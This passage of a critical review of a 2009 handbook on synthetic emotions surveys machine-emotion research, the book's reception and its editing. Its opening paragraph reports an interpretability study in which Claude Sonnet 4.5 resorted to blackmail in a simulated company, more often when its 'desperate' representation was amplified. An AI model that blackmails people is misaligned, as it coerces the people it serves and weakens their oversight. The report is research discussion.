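By 2026 the debate had moved to language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They then altered some of these representations to test the effect. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Strengthening the representation of "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and doing the opposite lowered it to 0%. They call such states functional emotions and do not claim that the model feels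 them.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, agree that conscious feeling is unnecessary but still think Claude falls short. In their view, emotions have two functions: they interpret a situation according to its context, and they reorganise processing in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. Goldenberg and Gross see some evidence of the first function in Claude. On the second, they object that the model runs a fixed computation each time, and that its emotion representations affect its output just as any other part of the context would.

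Their test is close to the editors' idea that an emotion reorders goals, though it does not require feeling. It is a good test, but the fixed computation does not settle whether a language model passes. The model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so a state could persist through a conversation and change what the model gives weight to. Researchers would have to measure whether this happens. Goldenberg and Gross also object that Claude's emotion patterns are consistent, while those in human brains vary between occasions. This seems to conflict with their view that a crowd can have a collective fear, since a crowd has no single brain to compare.

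### Guilt and good behaviour

The more freely a robot acts, the less its designers can predict what it will do, and the more they need some assurance that it will behave acceptably. Antoni Gomila and Alberto Amengual begin their chapter on moral emotions with this problem. They distinguish between keeping a robot's behaviour within what is permissible and giving it the abilities it needs to take part in moral relations. They argue that only a robot with those abilities would be fully autonomous.

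They illustrate the more modest aim with a control architecture that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. The laws of war and each army's rules of engagement set the minimum requirements. A robot must not kill innocent people, fire on combatants who are surrendering or attack its own side. Designers usually handle such rules by adding a layer of moral reasoning above the ordinary controls. Like a chess program, this layer looks ahead to the consequences of each action and excludes some actions altogether.

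Gomila and Amengual doubt that this method can capture morality as a whole. People's moral sense is extremely hard to write down as a set of rules, and such rules produce paradoxes, as they do in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. They prefer the view that a moral judgement is first of all a quick emotional response, which a person may examine more carefully afterwards. For example, someone who resents a broken promise already treats promises as binding and has a motive to object.

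They argue, roughly, that moral autonomy requires motivation as well as moral emotions. To take part in moral relations, a robot must respond to how agents treat one another with emotions such as guilt and indignation. To do that, it must judge events by how they affect it and its concerns. It can have concerns only if it has motivation of its own, because a robot to which nothing matters has no reason to treat anything as a wrong.

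Arkin has since put an emotion into a military architecture himself. *Moral Emotions for Robots* describes an "ethical adaptor" that uses a mathematical model of guilt. If an attack does unexpectedly heavy damage, the adaptor changes the robot's behaviour to make a recurrence less likely, and Arkin reports simulations of it in operation. The guilt comes after the damage, so the robot still needs rules to prevent the first mistake. In Gomila and Amengual's terms, the adaptor uses a moral emotion to keep behaviour permissible, but does not make the robot a participant in moral relations, in which it would have someone to apologise to.

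The argument does not show that having moral emotions leads to acting well. People feel indignant when they lose a fair contest, and soldiers who grieve for their friends sometimes take revenge on prisoners. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz states more generally that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions. A machine could reach a good decision by reasoning alone, and an affective machine could have selfish emotions or something like a mood disorder. Scheutz still thinks affect might help when there is too little time to calculate consequences, or in situations no designer foresaw. A machine that experienced something negative when it did harm, and acted to avoid that experience, would have some restraint on its behavior.

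Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models. Zare argues that a machine with a character would need three things beyond functional emotions: a body or some equivalent that it must regulate, so that events are good or bad for it; a continuous history; and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. The first closely resembles Gomila and Amengual's motivation. But Zare adds that a machine could meet all three conditions and still organise itself around indefensible ends.

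None of this refutes Gomila and Amengual. Their claim is about who can take part in moral relations, and people who take part in them often behave badly. But it does mean that their two aims can conflict. An army that wants a robot never to fire on a surrendering soldier has little reason to give it concerns of its own. Gomila and Amengual also end by suggesting limits to any straightforward analogy between natural and artificial systems. The analogy may fail for motivation, since animals owe their basic needs to evolution, while a robot's needs depend on a designer who could have chosen others.

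### Assumptions about users

In their 2010 article, the editors offer two possible explanations for the low standing of emotion in Western thought: the influence of Stoicism on Christianity, and a "patriarchal" habit of valuing "masculine" reason above more "feminine" ways of seeing the world. The handbook includes a chapter on gender by García-Ordaz and colleagues.

Adding emotion to machines does not remove that habit and may preserve it. In *Emotions in Relation*, Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) take Lester del Rey's 1938 story "Helen O'Loy" as a model of what social robotics aims to achieve. Two friends give a housekeeping robot emotional and social skills, and its users begin to treat it as a person they could even be intimate with. The robot that cooks, cleans and shows feeling has a woman's name. A company that gave its care robot a gentle female voice and its security robot a deep male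 one would rely on the same division of roles by gender, perhaps only because it expected customers to like it.

The handbook's last chapter, by Crutzen and Hein, is about AI that its users cannot see. The editors treat invisibility as a goal, writing in 2010 that designers should aim for computing environments that people do not perceive as foreign or raise important questions about. They also expect a well-designed emotional environment to arouse the user's empathy in the way its designers planned. Such effects can be easy to produce. In research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass that the editors cite, people who took a course on a computer judged the course more harshly when they gave their opinion on a different computer, apparently because they were being polite to the one that had taught them.

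If people respond socially to machines without meaning to, they have more need to know what the machines are doing. A room like The Panic Room that treated raised voices as a sign of danger would react the same way to a violent argument and a cheerful family dinner, and a family that couldn't see the sensors or the labels wouldn't know what to correct. The editors say that designers must face the problem of privacy from the start. But an environment that nobody questions would make people less disgusted at being recorded without protecting their privacy any better.

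### Whether to build affect at all

In his later paper, Scheutz considers the more basic choice of whether to give machines affect at all, and argues that designers do harm if they refuse. An elderly woman who winces as a robot helps her out of bed will expect some sympathy, and if the robot shows none, she may conclude that it does not care. Designers cannot avoid this by making the machine expressionless, because people interpret that as indifference.

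But designers may also do harm if they agree. Scheutz considers both machines that only display affect and machines that have it, and asks what happens when interaction with them fails or succeeds.

| Kind of machine | If the interaction fails | If the interaction succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Displays affect without having it | People suffer from its inappropriate responses | People form one-sided bonds with it, which it could exploit |
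| Has affect of its own | The person and the machine may both suffer | The machine becomes capable of suffering much as people do |

Scheutz rejects giving up human emotions as a solution, because people cannot do it and probably would not want to. He also thinks that commercial and scientific pressure makes it unrealistic to stop building intelligent machines. He therefore recommends continuing to develop machines with affect as the lesser evil. Some of his reasons appear elsewhere in the handbook, such as the value of computer models for psychology and of quick, approximate control. He also argues that complex machines may develop emotions that nobody designed, just as a computer with too little memory can spend most of its time moving data in and out of storage without having been built to do so. Something like guilt, which repeatedly interrupts a machine's deliberation, might arise in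 a similar way, and engineers who understood affect would be better able to prevent it.

Scheutz's last reason is the most controversial. People become attached even to Roomba vacuum cleaners, and only a machine with real affect could return the attachment. He acknowledges that building such machines would reduce some human suffering at the risk of making machines suffer.

The trade is a poor one in some cases, because a robot that can love may not love its owner, and a cruel owner could really hurt a robot that can suffer. Designers could also weaken people's attachment to robots by making them less like people. Scheutz thinks designers could hardly prevent attachment altogether, but a weaker attachment would still do less harm. Damiano and Dumouchel reject the view that emotional robots are a form of cheating. They would judge each kind of robot by the relationships it makes possible, so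 a robot that shows emotion without having any could be acceptable.

The dilemma also has a gap, because Scheutz's functional definition of affect leaves feeling aside, and a machine can't suffer without feeling. He fills the gap by assuming that a machine with humanlike awareness would be aware of its own negative states. MacLennan would say that this depends on facts about consciousness that nobody has established. If Scheutz is right, the harm could be very large, because a company can sell a million copies of the same robot.

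## How the book was received and used

The handbook seems to have received no independent reviews. The closest thing to one is a promotional comment on the publisher's page by Dylan Evans of University College Cork, who calls the book "a timely snapshot" of a young field and praises it as succinct, though it is 598 pages long. The only other entry under "Reviews and Testimonials" is by Vallverdú himself. Huma Shah announced the book on her blog in May 2009, but she had written its chapter on the Turing test and took the details from the publisher.

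A similar collection, *Affective Computing and Interaction*, did get a six-page review from Mason (2012) in the *International Journal of Synthetic Emotions*. Vallverdú edited that journal, so he could hardly have published a review of his own handbook there.

### Citations and reprints

ScienceGate, an online index of academic publications, lists an undated h-index of 5 for the handbook. This means that at least five of its 24 chapters have five or more citations each, and at least 19 have five or fewer.

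Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) gives citation counts for Vallverdú's work as of 1 February 2024. The table compares the editors' chapter on The Panic Room with some of his other publications.

| Work | Citations |
|---|---|
| *Modelling Hardwired Synthetic Emotions* (handbook chapter, 2009) | 6 |
| The same chapter, reprinted | 0 |
| *Chatterbox Challenge as a Test-Bed for Synthetic Emotions* (2010) | 11 |
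| *From Computational Emotional Models to HRI* (2013) | 7 |
| *Slime mould* (2018) | 67 |
| *Can machines talk?* (2016) | 83 |

Six citations in almost 15 years is very few. Vallverdú's most cited publication compares the early chatbot Eliza with modern dialogue systems, and his second most cited is about slime mould.

The low citation counts are better evidence about the book than about the research in it, because several contributors published similar material elsewhere. Researchers can cite Bartneck and Lyons's 2007 paper on faces instead of their chapter, and Lee-Johnson and Carnegie described their navigating robot in a 2010 article. The handbook's list price is $265.

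The publisher, IGI Global, also reprinted chapters in multi-volume sets. It included Scheutz and Schermerhorn's chapter on choosing goals in *Social Computing* in 2010, and Gomila and Amengual's chapter on moral emotions in *Machine Learning* in 2012. IGI Global was selecting from its own books, so the reprints are not evidence of outside interest in the chapters.

### The journal and the later collections

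The *International Journal of Synthetic Emotions* began in 2010 with Vallverdú as editor-in-chief. Its first volume included the article on the Chatterbox Challenge, which he wrote with Shah and Casacuberta. In 2012 he edited a second book for IGI Global, *Creating synthetic emotions through technological and robotic advancements*. The first eight of its nine chapters match, in author, title and order, the articles that dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists for the journal's first volume. The book therefore added very little new research. ScienceGate gives it an h-index of 1, possibly because readers cited the journal versions instead.

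The third book had more new material. At least half of the 20 chapters in the *Handbook of Research on Synthesizing Human Emotion in Intelligent Systems and Robotics* (2015) are by people who did not write for the 2009 handbook. Two of them developed ideas from the earlier book:

- Singh, Jha and Nair gave a robot memories of very good and very bad events, so that it would seek out the first kind and avoid the second. This resembles the second version of The Panic Room, but Singh and colleagues also tested their system on a real robot.
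- Lim and Okuno built a robot called MEI that learned to associate a caregiver's voice and movements with its own physical condition. A low battery or overheated motors counted as distress. This is a simple version of the bodily representation that MacLennan thought a robot would need for conscious emotions.

The 2015 book has an h-index of 3 on ScienceGate. IGI Global quotes a notice of it from ProtoView Book Abstracts that lists the topics but contains no evaluation of the contributors' work.

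Several contributors to the 2009 handbook stayed involved with the journal. Its editorial board list names Casacuberta as an associate editor, Gros, Shah and Psycharis as reviewers, and Vallverdú as one of three former editors-in-chief. Tom Adi, who wrote the handbook's chapter on language, published an article there in 2015. According to UABDivulga, the Universitat Autònoma's research magazine, Vallverdú also invited Shah and the roboticist Kevin Warwick to edit two special issues in honour of Alan Turing. Small fields often work this way, but most of this activity depended on one editor and one publisher, so it is weak evidence of demand from anyone else.

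The group did not agree on what a synthetic emotion was. A year after the handbook, Gros wrote that robots with emotional facial expressions "clearly do not" have true synthetic emotions, a standard that would exclude much of the handbook's first part. In the 2015 book, Eva Hudlicka still complained that builders of computational emotion models lacked common terminology and systematic design guidelines.

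The *International Journal of Synthetic Emotions* later moved away from its subject. In EconPapers' listing, all eight articles from 2015 relate to emotion or affective agents, but judging by their titles, none of the ten from 2017 do. The 2017 topics include a parking reservation system, network intrusion detection and a refrigerator that helps with recipes. Articles on emotion returned in 2018, mostly about extracting opinions from tweets and product reviews.

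The Information Resources Management Association described the journal's original mission as advancing the "creation of artificial devices with emotions". It is now the *Journal of Affective Computing and Human Interfaces*, edited by João Rodrigues, and has been open access since January 2023. In an interview with IGI Global, Rodrigues said its purpose was to help recognise, interpret, process and simulate human feelings. That aim is much closer to ordinary affective computing than to the machines with pain and pleasure that Casacuberta and Vallverdú called for in 2010.

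### Use by other researchers

There is little sign that current research on robot emotion relies on the handbook. Some outsiders have used the editors' ideas, but through other publications. In *De las emociones naturales a la emocionalidad artificial*, Biscaia Fernández (2021) cites their 2010 article for the term "synthetic emotion" and for the claim that emotions are at the core of rationality, but his bibliography does not include the handbook or any of its chapters. He prefers the term "artificial emotionality", which he divides into recognising, simulating, manipulating and feeling emotions. He thinks machines can already do the first two to some extent, while the other two face serious technical and philosophical difficulties.

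Biscaia Fernández also questions the value of emotion as a shortcut for machines. Emotions help people because careful thought is slow, but a superintelligent machine might think so quickly that it would not need a rough first answer. This objection has less force against the editors' other argument, that emotion shows an agent what matters, because faster reasoning would not have helped Damasio's office clerk.

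The term "synthetic emotions" is still in use, but this is not evidence of the handbook's influence. *EmoACT* (2025), which describes a framework for giving robots emotions, dates the idea to more than 20 years earlier, before the handbook appeared. It also identifies cognitive appraisal theory as the most studied basis for generating synthetic emotions. On that theory, an emotion depends on how someone judges an event in relation to their goals. Rodríguez and colleagues used this approach in the handbook, whereas the editors preferred to start with pain and pleasure.

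Other recent work draws on a separate literature. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026), a study of how people perceive the small robot Reachy Mini, cites psychological research on the social effects of emotion along with studies of robots' gestures, faces and musical sounds.

The field was also much larger than the group of researchers around the handbook. *A Survey of Robotics and Emotion* (Savery and Weinberg, 2020) found 1,427 publications on the subject from IEEE and ACM, the main professional bodies in engineering and computing. It examined 232 of them, about 16%, that gave the robot some internal processing of emotion. These mostly aimed to improve either interaction with people or the robot's performance, and the handbook's editors had hoped for both. The survey covered only IEEE and ACM publications, so it cannot show whether anyone used the handbook, which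 was published by IGI Global.

*Research Hotspots and Trends of Social Robot Interaction Design* provides a better test. It analysed the references in 2,416 papers on social robots, and one of the five main groups of references concerned emotional design. The analysis included only the 300 references, out of 75,022, that had at least 20 citations from 2014 to 2023. On the counts above, the editors' chapter and most of the others would have fallen far short. A chapter could miss this high threshold and still be useful, but most of the handbook's chapters were not among the works that social robot researchers commonly cited.

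### The quality of the editing

The text of the editors' chapter on the publisher's website contains two editing notes that someone forgot to delete. In a list of ideas behind bottom-up AI, the word "connectionism" is followed by an arrow and "veritat? No sería connectionism?", a mixture of Catalan and Spanish that means roughly "right? Wouldn't it be connectionism?" The second note, a few lines later, is about which preposition to use. Both notes also appear in the online text of the editors' 2013 article, which repeats several of the chapter's paragraphs almost word for word.

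The website may have used an earlier file than the printer did, so the notes may not be in the printed chapter. But they reappeared four years later, which suggests that the editors reused an uncorrected draft and that nobody caught the notes before the article went online. The online preface also misspells the names of two contributors, Schermerhorn and Lee-Johnson.

IGI Global states that every manuscript goes through "a rigorous double-blind peer review process", in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Typing errors do not contradict this, since reviewers assess research and copy-editors correct the text. But the editors' chapter would have been hard to anonymise, because its introduction refers to what "we have published extensively elsewhere" and then cites Casacuberta and Vallverdú by name. The reviewers may have received a version without those references,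 but they could still have recognised The Panic Room.

The abstracts raise more serious doubts about how demanding the reviewers were. Adi derives a theory of emotions from the sounds of 36 Old Arabic word roots, and counts a result as corroborated if it agrees with his own emotional experience or with results he has already corroborated. This makes him the judge of his own theory, and he could end up using an early mistake to corroborate later ones. A strict reviewer would have asked for evidence from other people.

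Psycharis reports that anxiety fell and learning improved when 20 undergraduates studied mechanics with a computer tutor. His abstract mentions no comparison group, so the students may have become less anxious because they got used to the material. The preface presents his chapter as an application of artificial emotion to teaching, but the abstract describes only the students' emotions, so the editors seem to have broadened their theme to include it.

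The standard of evidence was uneven. Raïevsky and Michaud, for example, tested how their model of anger and fear affected the decisions of simulated agents foraging together. The handbook places such work alongside chapters with much weaker evidence, and its preface gives readers little help in telling them apart.

### Vallverdú's later doubts

Vallverdú continued to work on machine emotion, but with a more biological approach. *A Cognitive Architecture for the Implementation of Emotions in Computing Systems* (2016), of which he was an author, bases its design on neurotransmitters. This is closer to Gros's starting point than to the two labels of The Panic Room. In 2017 he published an article called *Why Robots Must Have Synthetic Emotions?*

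Four years later, Vallverdú was much more sceptical. In *Anthropomorphic Transfer to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he says plainly that no machine has emotions. He thinks people project feelings onto machines because they need to perceive the world emotionally, just as they imagine that the sky is angry or that a pet turtle understands them. In his view, a robot that frowns and closes its mouth only seems angry to the person watching.

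This does not contradict the handbook, whose editors never said that existing robots felt anything. Vallverdú's view of Ekman's research changed more clearly. In 2010 he and Casacuberta relied on Ekman's work with islanders, but by 2021 he considered Ekman's model of six basic emotions "neither correct nor universally distributed" and thought engineers liked it because it was convenient to program. His doubts went back at least to 2013, when he published an article on "Ekman's paradox" in his own journal, according to dblp.

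In the 2021 essay, he is also less confident about the benefits of emotional machines than he was in the handbook's preface. He warns that designers overestimate those benefits and underestimate the power such machines have over people. His example is that users are more likely to follow directions from a kind but assertive artificial voice than from one that sounds unsure. He adds that Western men dominate the field and build their own views of emotion into its designs, a complaint that extends the handbook's chapter on gender.

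The warning about influence is the strongest part of the essay, because it holds whether or not the machine feels anything. His denial that machines have emotions has less support. He shows that a frown is poor evidence of anger, but he does not explain what would be better evidence, and MacLennan had left the question to future research.
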